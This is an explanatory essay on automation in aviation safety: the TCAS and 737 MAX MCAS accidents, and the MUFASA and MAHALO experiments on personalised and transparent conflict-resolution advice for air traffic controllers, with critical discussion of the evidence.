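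Engineers had developed a change to the TCAS software before the accident. The installed version could reverse its advisories only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, and these two descended almost level. Eurocontrol found that the modified version would have reversed the advisories, and that the aircraft would have passed safely if the Boeing's crew had responded. The new priority rule specifies which instruction pilots should follow, but it does not by itself show the controller what TCAS has advised.

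### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and Boeing's tests showed that they tended to push the nose up when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, was high. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowers the nose by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface of the tail. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the US accident investigators, the NTSB, the original version of MCAS acted when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but a high reading from one was enough.

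Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with electric trim switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS lowered the nose again.

Indonesian investigators called MCAS an undisclosed system in their report on the first crash, KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019). They found that nobody had told pilots how to respond quickly when it malfunctioned (Euronews, 2019). Crews did have a procedure for a "runaway stabiliser", one that keeps moving without a command. It includes using two cutout switches to disconnect the electric motor and then adjusting the stabiliser by hand.

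#### Three flights

The fault first appeared on a Lion Air flight that landed safely. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, the speed and height readings on the two sides disagreed, and MCAS began to lower the nose once the flaps were retracted. The crew countered it several times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain then used the cutout switches to disconnect the trim motor. When he reconnected it, the problem returned almost immediately, so he disconnected it for the rest of the flight.

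After landing, he told an engineer about the speed and altitude warnings and a pressure light. According to the KNKT, the crew's written defect entry was incomplete and nobody repaired the fault. The crew had never heard of MCAS, so they could hardly have identified it as the likely cause.

A different crew flew the aircraft next, on 29 October 2018, and encountered the same symptoms. They countered the first two nose-down movements and then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, during which MCAS could not act. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose more than twenty times in six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few movements, and all 189 people on board died. The effect of the missing information is clearest here, because the crew had stopped MCAS, presumably without knowing it, and then allowed it to start again.

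Nine days later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, ordered an expanded runaway-stabiliser procedure. It described the effects of a faulty sensor and told pilots to leave the motor disconnected for the rest of the flight.

Knowing which switches to use was not enough to save Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. According to the NTSB, which relied on the preliminary accident reports, the crew discussed the cutout switches after the second nose-down movement and then apparently used them. But the stabiliser was still set too far nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level until they could restore the trim. About half a minute before impact the electric trim worked again briefly, which suggests that someone had reconnected the motor. Five seconds later another automatic movement lowered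 the nose.

#### What Boeing expected pilots to do

Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement, correct it immediately and follow the runaway procedure if it continued. Boeing tested this with pilots in a simulator, but simulated only the stabiliser movement and not a failed sensor, so the test pilots did not face a shaking control column or disagreeing instruments. The pilots on the three real flights faced both, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

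Boeing used these assumptions to classify the hazard as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The category determines the safety requirements for equipment, procedures and training, so a mistake about how pilots would react could also weaken the engineering. The assumptions agreed with FAA guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already warned in 2002 that existing methods for assessing human error were not very satisfactory.

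MCAS's behaviour made the problem even harder to recognise. Boeing expected pilots to identify a *continuous* movement as a runaway, but MCAS moved the stabiliser for up to about ten seconds and then stopped. It also stopped when pilots used their trim switches, so a crew that did not know the five-second rule could have thought each correction had worked.

Transparency failed in two ways. The crews did not know about the function, and the cockpit alerts did not lead them to the remedy. The alerts were accurate but described several consequences of the faulty sensor at once. The NTSB recommended diagnostic displays that would help pilots find the most urgent action. The interaction design required pilots to keep repeating a correction, which their training had not prepared them to do. The organisational failures included Boeing's incomplete tests, the FAA's acceptance of the assumptions behind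 them and the unrepaired fault at Lion Air.

Secrecy alone does not explain the crashes. If MCAS had compared its two sensors, it would not have activated on any of these flights, whatever the pilots knew. The first Lion Air crew also recovered without knowing about MCAS, though only after making several corrections and trying the switches.

The redesign for the aircraft's return to service dealt with both problems. MCAS now acts only if both sensors agree and only once in response to a false reading, and pilots can overcome its maximum effect with the control column, as Boeing explained in 2019 while regulators were still reviewing the changes. Boeing also updated the crew manuals and pilot training. The software changes protect even a pilot who has never heard of MCAS. The TCAS priority rule has a similar advantage, because a pilot can follow it without working out why the machine and the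 controller disagree. Transparency was needed in both cases, but the remedies did not rely on it alone.

### Fixed rules and learned behaviour

Engineers wrote the rules that TCAS and MCAS followed, and neither system learned from data. This is why Eurocontrol could replay the Überlingen encounter and confirm that TCAS had worked as designed, and why Boeing could have explained MCAS to pilots in a page of the manual. If learned systems are harder to predict, as Endsley and Kirwan argue, their manufacturers may not be able to explain them so briefly.

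These accidents cannot test that argument, because neither involved a learned system. Investigators studied them because they ended in disaster, so they also cannot show how often crews work safely with automation they only partly understand. They do show that hidden behaviour can kill even when the machine is simple and its makers know exactly what it will do, but whether AI increases that danger remains an open question.

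## The MUFASA experiments: advice that copies the controller's own solutions

Personalisation played no part in the Überlingen and 737 MAX accidents, so the case for it has to come from experiments. In MUFASA, a European research project that began in 2011, Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn asked whether controllers would accept advice from a machine that solved conflicts exactly as they did. Because no such machine existed, the researchers recorded controllers solving conflicts by hand, disguised the traffic, and later showed them their own solutions as if a computer had produced them.

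### The theory of strategic conformance

Controllers often rejected the tools that engineers built to help them with conflicts, and MUFASA was a response to this problem. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017), the doctoral thesis that grew out of the project, gives the example of URET, a conflict detector. Its warnings often came after controllers had spotted the conflict themselves, so they used it mainly to amend routes and to replace their flight strips, the slips on which they keep track of each flight. Eurocontrol based another tool, CORA, on controllers' own rules of thumb and had it list several solutions that most of them would recognise. Controllers who tried CORA liked it overall but doubted some of its solutions and spent a lot of time searching the list for one they preferred. Preferences also varied by place. Controllers in Lisbon tended to turn aircraft, while those in Malmö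 tended to change the aircraft's height.

Westin proposed matching the advice to the individual controller instead of the group. Strategic conformance means matching both the controller's solution and the apparent reasoning behind it. A controller who sees the turn they would have chosen is likely to assume that the machine's advice rests on the same reasoning, so they have less to work out.

The theory applies to problems with several good answers and no agreed way of ranking them. When two aircraft converge at right angles, a controller can send either one behind the other, send one in front, or turn both slightly. Sending one behind needs little further monitoring, while turning both shares the delay more fairly. An algorithm that minimises the distance flown may produce a different solution from a controller who mainly wants one that needs no more attention.

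Westin expected conformance to matter most when a tool is new. Controllers learn to trust a tool by using it, but they may refuse to use one they do not yet trust. Advice in a familiar style might get them started. This theory concerns whether controllers accept advice, not whether their own solutions are the best ones.

### Recording, disguising and replaying

The idea of a disguised replay came from an earlier experiment by Fuld and colleagues, in which operators watched recordings of their own work without knowing it was theirs. They were more willing to blame automation than themselves for the faults they saw.

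Borst, Westin and Hilburn, in *An Investigation into the Use of Novel Conflict Detection and Resolution Automation* (2012), first tried the manual part of the method with three retired controllers and two aerospace students. The students kept all their aircraft safely apart, but the controllers let aircraft get too close in half of the scenarios. The controllers had a lower-resolution screen, which made distances harder to judge, and they were sceptical of the unfamiliar solution space diagram. After feedback from controllers, the researchers simplified the diagram to a ring around the selected aircraft, coloured at the headings that would lead to a conflict at the aircraft's current speed.

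Sixteen controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland took part in the main trial. Twelve worked en-route positions, which handle aircraft between airports; three were finishing their en-route training; and one worked in a tower. They had 2.5 years of experience on average.

In the first week, each controller handled 16 two-minute traffic scenarios by hand. All the aircraft flew at the same height, so the controllers could only turn them or change their speed. The researchers had made the 16 scenarios from four originals by rotating each one to make four versions, renaming the points where aircraft left the sector, and adding other traffic to draw attention away from the two aircraft in conflict.

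The researchers then spent two weeks turning the recorded solutions into advisories. In the final week, the same controllers handled the same traffic with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half of the advisories copied the controller's own solution to the conflict. The other half copied a colleague's different solution, such as moving the other aircraft or changing a speed instead of a heading. The controllers had fifteen seconds to accept or reject each advisory. They knew that every advisory would resolve the conflict but might not be the best solution, and afterwards they said they had not recognised any of their own solutions.

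This design has a great advantage over comparing a person with an algorithm, because both kinds of advice came from working controllers, were safe, and appeared on the same display under the same label.

### More acceptance, and faster

*Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) reported that the controllers accepted copies of their own solutions more often, agreed with them more and responded to them faster. The thesis gives the figures for all three differences, which are statistically significant.

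| Measure | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Advisories accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Agreement, in standard deviations from the average rating | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Average time to respond | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

Westin describes this as a third more acceptances, which is the relative increase. The absolute increase is 18 percentage points. Each controller received 16 advisories of each kind, so the average controller accepted about three more of their own solutions than of their colleagues'.

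Traffic load affected acceptance almost as much as the source of the solution did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of advisories in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones. Westin suggests that under time pressure they may not have evaluated the advice fully, which is a reason for caution in using acceptance to measure success. Every advisory in the trial was safe, so accepting more of them did no harm. In a real control room some advice would be wrong, and the trial could not show whether controllers would notice a bad solution as readily when it came in their own style.

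The researchers also varied what happened if the controller did nothing. In one condition the advisory lapsed after fifteen seconds, and in the other the system carried it out. This made no detectable difference, probably because controllers seldom let the time run out. A distracted controller might well let it run out, but the trial was too short and too absorbing to test that.

One weakness is how the researchers chose the colleague's solution. It had to differ from the controller's own, but in some scenarios most controllers favoured the same approach, so they were shown an unpopular solution. It may have been unpopular because it was worse. Westin acknowledges that the geometry of all four conflicts favoured certain solutions. Some of the 18 points may therefore reflect a preference for the more obvious solution, regardless of whose it was. Researchers could separate this from a preference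 for one's own solution by giving controllers with unusual habits a choice between their own solution and the popular one.

### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

Controllers rejected about a quarter of the replays of their own solutions, the result that most surprised the researchers. TU Delft's project page, *MUFASA 2*, reports 61 rejections out of 256 replays, or 23.8%. The thesis gives 64, or 25%, which fits its overall total of 337 accepted advisories.

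Some of the replays may have been poor matches for what the controller preferred. Westin points out that a controller might have learned from the first week, or remembered a recorded solution as having worked badly. This may also explain the response times. Controllers took 7.2 seconds over a colleague's solution and 6.0 over their own, although Westin had expected them to reject a colleague's faster because the mismatch would be more obvious.

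Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015), tested three other explanations: controllers might be biased against machines, the display might have made the advice hard to understand, or controllers might be inconsistent. Fourteen Swedish controllers took part, five of them experienced and nine still in training. The method was much the same, but the controllers had only one conflict to solve. Two aircraft flying at the same speed on perpendicular tracks would meet in the middle of the sector.

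#### Bias against a machine

People show source bias when they treat the same advice differently depending on who or what they think it comes from. Earlier research suggested that people expect machines to perform very well and lose trust in them quickly after an error, but forgive other people more easily. Controllers who held machines to a stricter standard might reject a solution from a computer that they would have accepted from a colleague.

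To test this, the researchers told the five experienced controllers in one session that another controller had made the advisories, and in the other that automation had generated them. An on-screen label repeated this each time. A technical fault lost part of one controller's data, but the acceptance data for all five remained. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 advisories. Because they accepted nearly all of them, the experiment could not show whether the label, or the match with the controller's own style, made any difference.

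Two of the five said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. One controller, who had followed every suggestion, said they "had no reason to distrust them". This is reasonable in a simulator where all the advice is safe, but it makes a click on "accept" weak evidence of what a controller thinks of a solution.

The questionnaires showed a small preference for the human adviser, although two of the five controllers gave neutral answers throughout. The largest difference was that controllers judged the human's solutions to be more like their own, even though the solutions were the same under both labels. Strategic conformance depends on how similar the machine's approach *appears*, so if a label can change that, copying a person's solutions accurately may not be enough to make the machine seem to think as they do. The evidence for this is weak, however, because only five controllers took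 part.

#### An unclear display

The experiment with the nine trainees tested whether controllers had rejected advice because they did not understand the reason for it. The trainees used two versions of the solution space diagram. The first, the ring from the main trial, shows conflicts only at the aircraft's current speed, so the user has to scroll through other speeds to see their effect. The second shows the whole range of speeds at once and draws each conflict as a triangle, whose shape also helps the user identify the aircraft causing it.

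The trainees said the fuller display gave them a better overview and a better understanding of why the system had suggested a solution, though they found it much more cluttered. They accepted the same number of advisories, 13 of 18, with each display. The fuller display added transparency about the traffic, but Westin and colleagues note that neither version explained why the system preferred one solution to another.

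The effect of personalisation was also weak in this group. The trainees accepted 14 of 18 advisories that copied their own solutions and 12 of 18 that copied a colleague's. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support*, a 2016 paper on the trainees, reports that the effect was not significant. Trainees may not yet have settled habits for a machine to match, or the group may have been too small to reveal a real effect. The difference was in the same direction as in the main trial, but it could easily be chance, so the follow-up did not confirm the earlier result.

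A less expected finding was that the display may have changed what the trainees wanted. With the fuller version, they tended to use speed changes more and gave their highest agreement ratings to colleagues' solutions. The researchers had recorded the trainees' own solutions on the simpler ring, where speed changes are harder to plan. Once the trainees could see more options, their earlier choices may no longer have looked best. The differences in agreement were not significant, but the possibility is important for designers because a model of a controller's habits may become outdated when the organisation upgrades the display.

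#### Inconsistency over time

All 14 controllers solved the conflict by hand four times, without realising it was repeated. The researchers described their solutions in several ways: which aircraft they moved and in which direction, whether they moved one or both, which aircraft ended up ahead, and whether the first aircraft they moved went behind the other or in front of it. They counted a controller as consistent if at least three of the four solutions matched.

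By the last of these descriptions, seven controllers habitually went behind, four went in front and three did each twice. All five experienced controllers were consistent, compared with six of the nine trainees. But the controllers were much less consistent in the details, and only three of the 14 regularly turned the same aircraft to the right.

Some of the broader consistency may be luck. A controller who chose between "behind" and "in front" by tossing a coin would have a 10 in 16 chance of making the same choice at least three times out of four. About nine of the 14 controllers would therefore pass by chance, and eleven did. It is more convincing that ten controllers solved the conflict the same way all four times according to at least one description. For any single two-way choice, that would happen by chance only one time in eight, but each controller had several chances to pass because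 there were several descriptions.

Asking the controllers about their habits would not have been a good substitute for watching them. Seven of the 14 regularly solved the conflict by having one particular aircraft pass behind the other. When the researchers later asked all 14 how they would solve it, none proposed sending that aircraft behind, and four proposed sending the other one behind.

Inconsistency remains the leading explanation for why controllers rejected their own solutions, although the follow-up did not prove it. Westin and colleagues concluded that the variation they saw was large enough to account for the rejections in the main trial, but acknowledged that the original replays might have captured the wrong aspect of a controller's style. The controllers they observed in Sweden were also not the ones who had rejected their own solutions in Ireland. A more direct test would check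 whether the controllers whose manual solutions varied most also rejected the most replays.

### Consistent with oneself, different from others

The thesis re-examines the manual solutions from Shannon to show when personalisation could work. In one of the four conflicts, nine of the 16 controllers varied in which aircraft they sent ahead, so they had no stable preference for a machine to copy. In another, all 16 regularly sent the same aircraft ahead, so a single design would have suited everybody.

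Personalisation therefore requires people to be consistent with themselves and to differ from each other on the same feature of the task, which is hard to satisfy. Westin found that controllers were fairly consistent in broad choices, such as whether to go behind or in front, but often agreed with each other on them. They differed much more in details, such as which way to turn and by how many degrees, but were also less consistent with themselves there. Only two of the 16 controllers dealt with the aircraft consistently across all four conflicts.

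This suggests personalising less than the main trial did. Its replays copied the choice of aircraft, the kind of manoeuvre and its direction, including details that the controller might have chosen differently the next day. If a controller has a stable preference for passing behind or in front, a system could instead learn that preference and work out the exact turn by other means. The researchers would first have to repeat the same conflict more than four times, because four solutions are too few to distinguish a weak habit from chance.

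### From a replay to a learning system

A replay is only a stand-in for a system that learns. The replay had an unrealistic advantage because the controller faced exactly the same conflict again, whereas a learning system would have to predict the controller's choices in traffic neither had seen. But a learning system could draw on hundreds of past decisions, while a replay might copy one the controller regretted. The main trial therefore does not set an upper or lower limit on what a real system could achieve. The later MAHALO project tested the idea more realistically by training personal models on controllers' solutions.

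Kirwan and Flynn objected, in connection with CORA, that a tool built on controllers' strategies may offer no advantage over the controllers and will repeat their mistakes. Westin and colleagues replied that a new system could begin by solving conflicts as its user does, then move towards better solutions as the user came to trust it.

The plan is risky because the controller would have learned to accept advice because it looked familiar, and the system would then change its behaviour while relying on that trust. Westin warns in the thesis that personalised systems can influence trust and acceptance regardless of how well they perform. They might therefore increase automation bias along with acceptance. The MUFASA trials included no unsafe advisories, but an experiment could measure this effect by including some in the controller's own style and others in a colleague's, and counting how many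 of each the controller caught.

Westin also sees a drawback for the team. Controllers often work in pairs and hand traffic over to one another, so each has to understand what the other is doing and why. This is partly why training makes their methods more alike. Advice that reinforces each controller's habits could speed up that controller's work but leave the next one with a plan that is harder to follow.

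## The MAHALO experiment: personalisation and transparency tested together

MAHALO, a European project that ran until November 2022, aimed to replace MUFASA's replays with a machine that learned each controller's style, and to find out whether controllers also needed explanations of its advice. The project's main experiment varied personalisation and transparency together, with working controllers in Italy and Sweden. The results differed between the two countries, perhaps partly because the machine's advice also differed.

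### Familiar advice or explained advice

An adviser can offer personalisation, transparency, both or neither. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) set out these combinations in a grid in *Learning for Air Traffic Management* and give each a nickname.

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Low conformance | "Stupid AI" does something strange, and the controller does not understand why | "Peculiar AI" does something strange, but the controller understands why |
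| High conformance | "Confusing AI" does the right thing, but the controller does not understand why | "Perfect AI" does the right thing, and the controller understands why |

In this grid, "the right thing" means what the controller would have done. That definition is risky in a control room, where an unfamiliar turn may be safer than the one the controller would have made.

Westin and colleagues expected a fuller display to improve controllers' responses to advice, most of all when the advice did not match the controller's own solution.

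### Nine combinations

The experiment crossed three kinds of advice with three displays, and every controller worked with all nine combinations. Personal advice matched the individual's past solutions, group advice matched the habits of the participating controllers as a whole, and optimised advice was not based on anyone's habits. The simplest display drew a line along the advised heading. The next added the solution space diagram. The fullest also included a sentence about the chosen solution and its target closest point of approach.

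In *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, Bonelli, Borst and colleagues call the diagram "domain transparency", because it shows how nearby traffic limits an aircraft's options, and the sentence "agent transparency", because it gives the system's rationale. Neither shows how the underlying model works. Cocchioni and colleagues doubt that controllers need to understand a neural network in the way its developers do.

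Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, in six traffic scenarios repeated six times each. Every conflict involved two aircraft at the same altitude that would have collided without intervention. Four to six weeks later, they supervised a simulated agent that did the routine work, such as handing flights over to the next sector, and proposed a turn when it detected a conflict. The controllers faced two of the original conflicts nine times each, one with flight paths that met at 68 degrees and the other at 134 degrees.

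The controller could accept the turn, adjust it by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude. Only the Swedish version let them reject the advice and move the other aircraft instead, so in Italy "acceptance" measured how much the controllers altered the advice. After each response the simulator paused while the controller rated how far they agreed with the advice, how closely it resembled their own solution and how well they understood it. The researchers also recorded workload, response time and any change to the advised separation.

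Thirty-four controllers took part. Westin and colleagues excluded two because of faulty data and analysed 18 in Italy, with an average of 21 years' experience, and 14 in Sweden, with an average of 16.5. Other papers from the project give totals of 35 and 36. The figure of 36 probably includes two people who did the manual session but missed the main trial. The group models were trained on 720 manual solutions from Italy and 1,296 in total, which is exactly what 20 and 36 controllers would produce by solving 36 conflicts each.

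### Where the advice came from

The researchers planned to train a separate neural network on each controller's solutions. The network would receive a small image of the solution space diagram and choose one of sixteen labels for the turn, most of them covering a range of five degrees. For example, if a controller turned aircraft A 15 degrees to the right, that solution would get the label "aircraft A, 11–15 degrees". They had some reason for optimism, because van Rooijen and colleagues had already trained such networks on twelve novices and found that these personal models predicted a participant's actions better than models trained on everyone's data.

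The method failed with the professionals. Each controller had supplied only six solutions to each conflict, and most had varied which aircraft they moved, which way they turned it and how much separation they left. The personal networks were unstable, so the researchers identified regular patterns in each controller's solutions and used them to build the personal advice by hand. (Bonelli and colleagues, who wrote before the Swedish trial had finished, describe this advice as an exact replay of the controller's earlier solution.) Only the group model, which had far more data, learned from controllers as the project had intended, so MAHALO did not test a machine that had learned an individual's style.

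The optimised advice came from an algorithm that treats aircraft rather like electric charges. Other aircraft repel the aircraft being steered, its destination attracts it, and the combined forces give a heading. The heading depends on settings such as how much separation to aim for and how far ahead to look. A second program adjusted these settings by trial and error to keep aircraft safely apart while diverting them as little as possible.

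This produced different advice at the two sites because the researchers gave the program different settings to choose from. In Italy it proposed a turn of about 15 degrees 20 seconds into the scenario and aimed for a separation of 6.6 or 7.7 nautical miles, depending on the conflict. In Sweden it gave its advice after 96 to 114 seconds and aimed for 10.7 or 10.5 nautical miles. Turning later and aiming for a wider separation requires a much larger turn, since the same turn made half as far from the crossing point gives roughly half the separation. Comparing Italian and Swedish controllers therefore also means comparing two differently configured optimisers.

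### Results in Italy and Sweden

The table shows how the kind of advice affected both agreement and how far controllers changed the advised separation. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the kind of advice had no effect.

| Site and angle | Target of optimised advice | Agreement | Average change to advised separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68° | 6.6 nautical miles | Higher for optimised than for personal or group advice (p = .003) | Personal 1.62, group 1.52, optimised 0.54 |
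| Italy, 134° | 7.7 nautical miles | Depended on the display (p = .011) | No significant difference |
| Sweden, 68° | 10.7 nautical miles | Higher for personal and optimised than for group advice (p < .001) | Personal 0.70, group 1.45, optimised 2.02 |
| Sweden, 134° | 10.5 nautical miles | Higher for personal and group than for optimised advice (p < .001) | Largest for optimised advice |

In the first Italian conflict, the controllers generally accepted the optimised turn unchanged and made small adjustments to the others. They also rated the optimised advice as more like their own solution than the personal advice, and this difference was statistically significant with the simplest display. Because these controllers did not recognise the hand-built personal advice as their own way of working, this result is weak evidence about whether they would have liked advice that really was personal.

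Personal advice did better in Sweden. Controllers generally accepted it unaltered in both conflicts, and in the first they responded to it faster than to group advice. But they didn't agree with it significantly more than with both alternatives in either conflict. In one, it tied with the optimised advice for the highest agreement, and in the other it tied with the group advice. The best case for personal advice is that it was the only kind to do well in both conflicts, while group advice and optimised advice each did badly in one.

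How much the display showed had no significant main effect on any measure. Any differences tended to go against the fuller displays. With 18 people at one site and 14 at the other, the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

Display and advice did interact in the second Italian conflict. As the display became fuller, agreement with the group advice rose, while agreement with the personal and optimised advice fell. This does not fit the prediction that transparency would help most with unfamiliar advice, because agreement fell for the optimised advice, which ignored everyone's habits, as well as for the personal advice, which was supposed to match the individual's.

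The findings on acceptance are harder to interpret than those on agreement. Westin and colleagues compared all nine combinations in a single test and found significant differences in three of the four conflicts, but such a test cannot separate the effect of the advice from that of the display. Only two of the follow-up comparisons passed the researchers' strict threshold. In both Swedish conflicts, controllers with one of the displays responded differently to optimised and group advice, but their preference in one conflict was the reverse of that in the other.

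### How much separation a controller likes

Westin and colleagues then looked for a simpler explanation. In the manual session, the controllers' average separations tended to fall into two clusters. The researchers therefore divided each site's controllers into two equal groups by how close their usual separation was to the target used in the optimised advice.

The closer group generally responded better. In the second Italian conflict, when the display included the sentence, the typical controller in the closer group left the advised separation unchanged, while the typical controller in the other group changed it by 2.57 nautical miles. In the second Swedish conflict, the closer group reduced the separation by about 1 nautical mile and the other group by more than 3.

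The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data, so it calls for some caution. Seven measures, three displays and four conflicts give 84 possible comparisons, of which about four would look significant by chance. Eleven were significant, and ten of these favoured the closer group. The measures overlap, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests the pattern is probably real. The pattern is also plausible, because a difference in separation is easy to notice and correct.

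### An adviser that aims for 10.7 nautical miles

A controller who usually leaves 7 nautical miles between aircraft is safely above the usual en-route minimum of 5. If this controller receives the optimised advice in the first Swedish conflict on the simplest display, they see a line to the right that looks rather generous and have to estimate how much separation it will produce. They may well accept the advice.

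The diagram shows that the advised heading is well clear of the conflict zone and that a smaller turn would be clear too. The controller then learns from the sentence that the system's target is 10.7 nautical miles, 3.7 more than they would leave, so they adjust the heading five degrees back towards the aircraft's route before sending the instruction. A colleague who likes to leave 10 reads the same sentence and accepts the turn.

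In the data, the first controller's response is worse with the fuller display. The controller nudges instead of accepting, agreement has probably fallen, and the change to the separation is larger. Yet the aircraft remain safe, and the turned aircraft flies a slightly shorter route. The sentence in the fuller display also let the controller make an informed choice, rather than accept a separation without knowing what it was, as happened with the simple display.

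Westin and colleagues therefore argue that transparency should help people judge whether advice suits the situation, whether or not they agree with it. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the project's final summary, states that transparency should raise acceptance of a good algorithm and lower acceptance of a poor one; if so, lower acceptance can mean that the display is working.

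It can also mean that the display is incomplete. Suppose a system aims for 10.7 because strong winds make the aircraft's speeds uncertain. A controller who sees only the number compares it with their usual separation and trims the margin that allowed for the wind. MAHALO's sentence gave controllers the system's target separation but not the reason it was better than the one they preferred. Westin and colleagues identify that reason as the next thing a system should be able to explain. The experiment could not distinguish sensible nudges from harmful ones, because it measured how far controllers departed from the advice, not whether they were right to do so.

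### Whether the data support the conclusions

Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes an AI adviser more acceptable and easier to work with. The Swedish results partly support this, but those for the first Italian conflict contradict it. The results from both countries are consistent with controllers responding well to advice that resembles what they would have done, whichever model produced it. The Italian controllers preferred the optimised advice and also thought it was the most like their own.

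Even this result is less certain than it sounds. The controllers rated agreement and similarity in the same pause, so those who liked a turn may have been more inclined to rate it as similar to their own. Timing may also matter, since the Italian optimiser proposed an early, gentle turn and the Swedish one a late turn with a wide margin. Perhaps most controllers like early, gentle turns, whatever their personal habits. The three kinds of advice could differ at once in the aircraft chosen, the direction, size and timing of the turn, and the target separation. A cleaner experiment would vary only the separation.

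The conclusion about transparency has weaker support. Westin and colleagues say that personalised systems "may" lessen the need for it. Cocchioni and colleagues go further, claiming that personalised advice with little transparency, which they nicknamed "Confusing AI", was the most beneficial combination. They argue that controllers do not need transparency as long as the system is doing the right thing.

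The main evidence that personalisation and transparency affect each other is the interaction in the second Italian conflict, where controllers agreed less with personal advice as the display showed more information. Lower agreement does not show that the information was unnecessary. More importantly, a controller cannot know in advance that the system is right, and checking this is one of the main reasons for wanting transparency. A familiar turn may need less explanation when it is correct, but MAHALO, like MUFASA, was not designed to include wrong turns, so it could not test whether controllers can also do without the explanation when the turn is wrong.

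### Acceptance is not safety

The main objection to this research is that it treats acceptance as a sign of success. Some MUFASA controllers had accepted advice they disagreed with, and Bonelli and colleagues themselves note that acceptance and agreement often differ. Kirwan and Flynn objected to CORA because a tool built on controllers' strategies will repeat the controllers' mistakes, and this objection also applies to personalised advice.

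Suppose a controller habitually turns the second aircraft behind the first and tends to overlook slower traffic near the edge of the sector. A model of that controller's habits learns to propose the same turn. If it does so when a slower aircraft is in the way, the controller, who would have made the same mistake alone, recognises the familiar solution and accepts it. An independent second judgement might have caught the error, but the model's proposal copies the controller's own habit. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* warns that developers must not make such systems too "persuasive", and adds that researchers on air traffic control tools have paid little attention to the problem.

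The project's final summary raises the related concern that advice can steer people even when they are free to change it. MAHALO's system always proposed one turn by one aircraft. Some controllers prefer to turn both aircraft slightly, and no advice in that format could match that preference. The summary also repeats Bainbridge's point that checking a machine's advice adds work.

Cocchioni and colleagues answer the objection in their guidelines. They want future systems to do more than imitate people. A system should look for the best solution first, adjust it to the individual's preferences where feasible, and explain itself when it goes against them. They also recommend testing personalised systems against performance targets, since a system that imitates a controller well may still manage traffic poorly. Westin and colleagues had suggested in 2020, before the trial, that a system that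 knows a user's preferences is well placed to explain why it departs from them.

This is a good answer to the charge of copying. In the example, an optimiser that did not learn from the controller would account for the slower aircraft and propose a different turn. Because that turn departed from the controller's habit, it would trigger an explanation when the controller most needed one. But MAHALO only compared personalised advice with optimised advice and did not test a system that combined them.

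The answer also assumes that "best" can be defined. For the same pair of conflicts, MAHALO's optimiser targeted a separation of about 7 nautical miles in one country and more than 10 in the other, because its designers had given it different options. An explanation of why a solution is better is only as good as the objective behind it. When the objective is clear, such as keeping a safe distance from a third aircraft, there is a strong case for overriding a controller's habit. When the choice is between 7 and 10 nautical miles, overriding it may do little more than replace one habit with another.

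### The guidelines

Cocchioni and colleagues drew twenty numbered guidelines from the experiments, the controllers' comments and workshops. Two are about the design of the learning system, thirteen are about personalisation and five are about transparency. They then give advice on interaction and a general principle in prose.

The MAHALO team recommends collecting a large amount of data over a long period and designing the system at several levels of complexity, so that a simpler version is available if the data cannot support the ambitious one. MAHALO had needed such a fallback for its personal models. Although the project built a learned adviser for last-minute conflicts, the team thinks learned optimisation is better suited to planning further ahead, and that conventional algorithms are more predictable for last-minute conflicts.

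The guidelines on personalisation name separation distance as a suitable preference to include. They recommend involving controllers in developing the models, and personalising only where individuals are consistent in their own choices and differ from their colleagues. Advice should arrive before the controller has decided what to do, since later advice can only confirm or contradict the decision. Another guideline states that advice modelled on the group has no added benefit, which is hard to reconcile with the second Swedish conflict, where controllers agreed with group advice far more than with optimised advice.

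The guidelines prioritise transparency when the system and the person would act differently or the person does not understand the output. Cocchioni and colleagues would let controllers decide what to see and when. They think that under time pressure a controller may want only the target separation as an explanation. That information seems to have led some controllers to change the advice, so even a minimal explanation can affect what people do.

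The advice on interaction is that controllers should be able to accept, nudge, change or reject what the system proposes, using the menu they already use to instruct aircraft. Cocchioni and colleagues reason that people with final responsibility for safety need the authority to go with it. They expect controllers sometimes to make an optimal solution slightly worse, but believe the flexibility is worth the loss. The controllers generally liked this flexibility. However, the researchers did not test the effect of these options by varying them, the way they did with advice and display. Only the Swedish controllers could reject advice, and the two trials differed in too many other ways to show what that option contributed. MAHALO therefore provides experimental evidence on personalisation and transparency, but its evidence on interaction is mainly the controllers' opinions.

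*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) contains a revised list, which also draws on a parallel project called ARTIMATION. The new list omits the claim about group advice. It also replaces the claim that a personalised system "does not require high transparency" with the weaker claim that personalisation may reduce the need for it. It warns that the parameters that define an optimal solution may be the wrong ones for a particular operational situation, as the two optimisers illustrate. It also recommends transparency for tasks without tight time limits, which would exclude many urgent conflicts.

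The same paper predicts that personalisation, transparency and human-machine interaction "will become more decisive" as human-AI teaming spreads through safety-critical organisations. This prediction may be true, but MAHALO is not evidence for it, because the experiment did not include an older, rule-based adviser for comparison.

### Later trials

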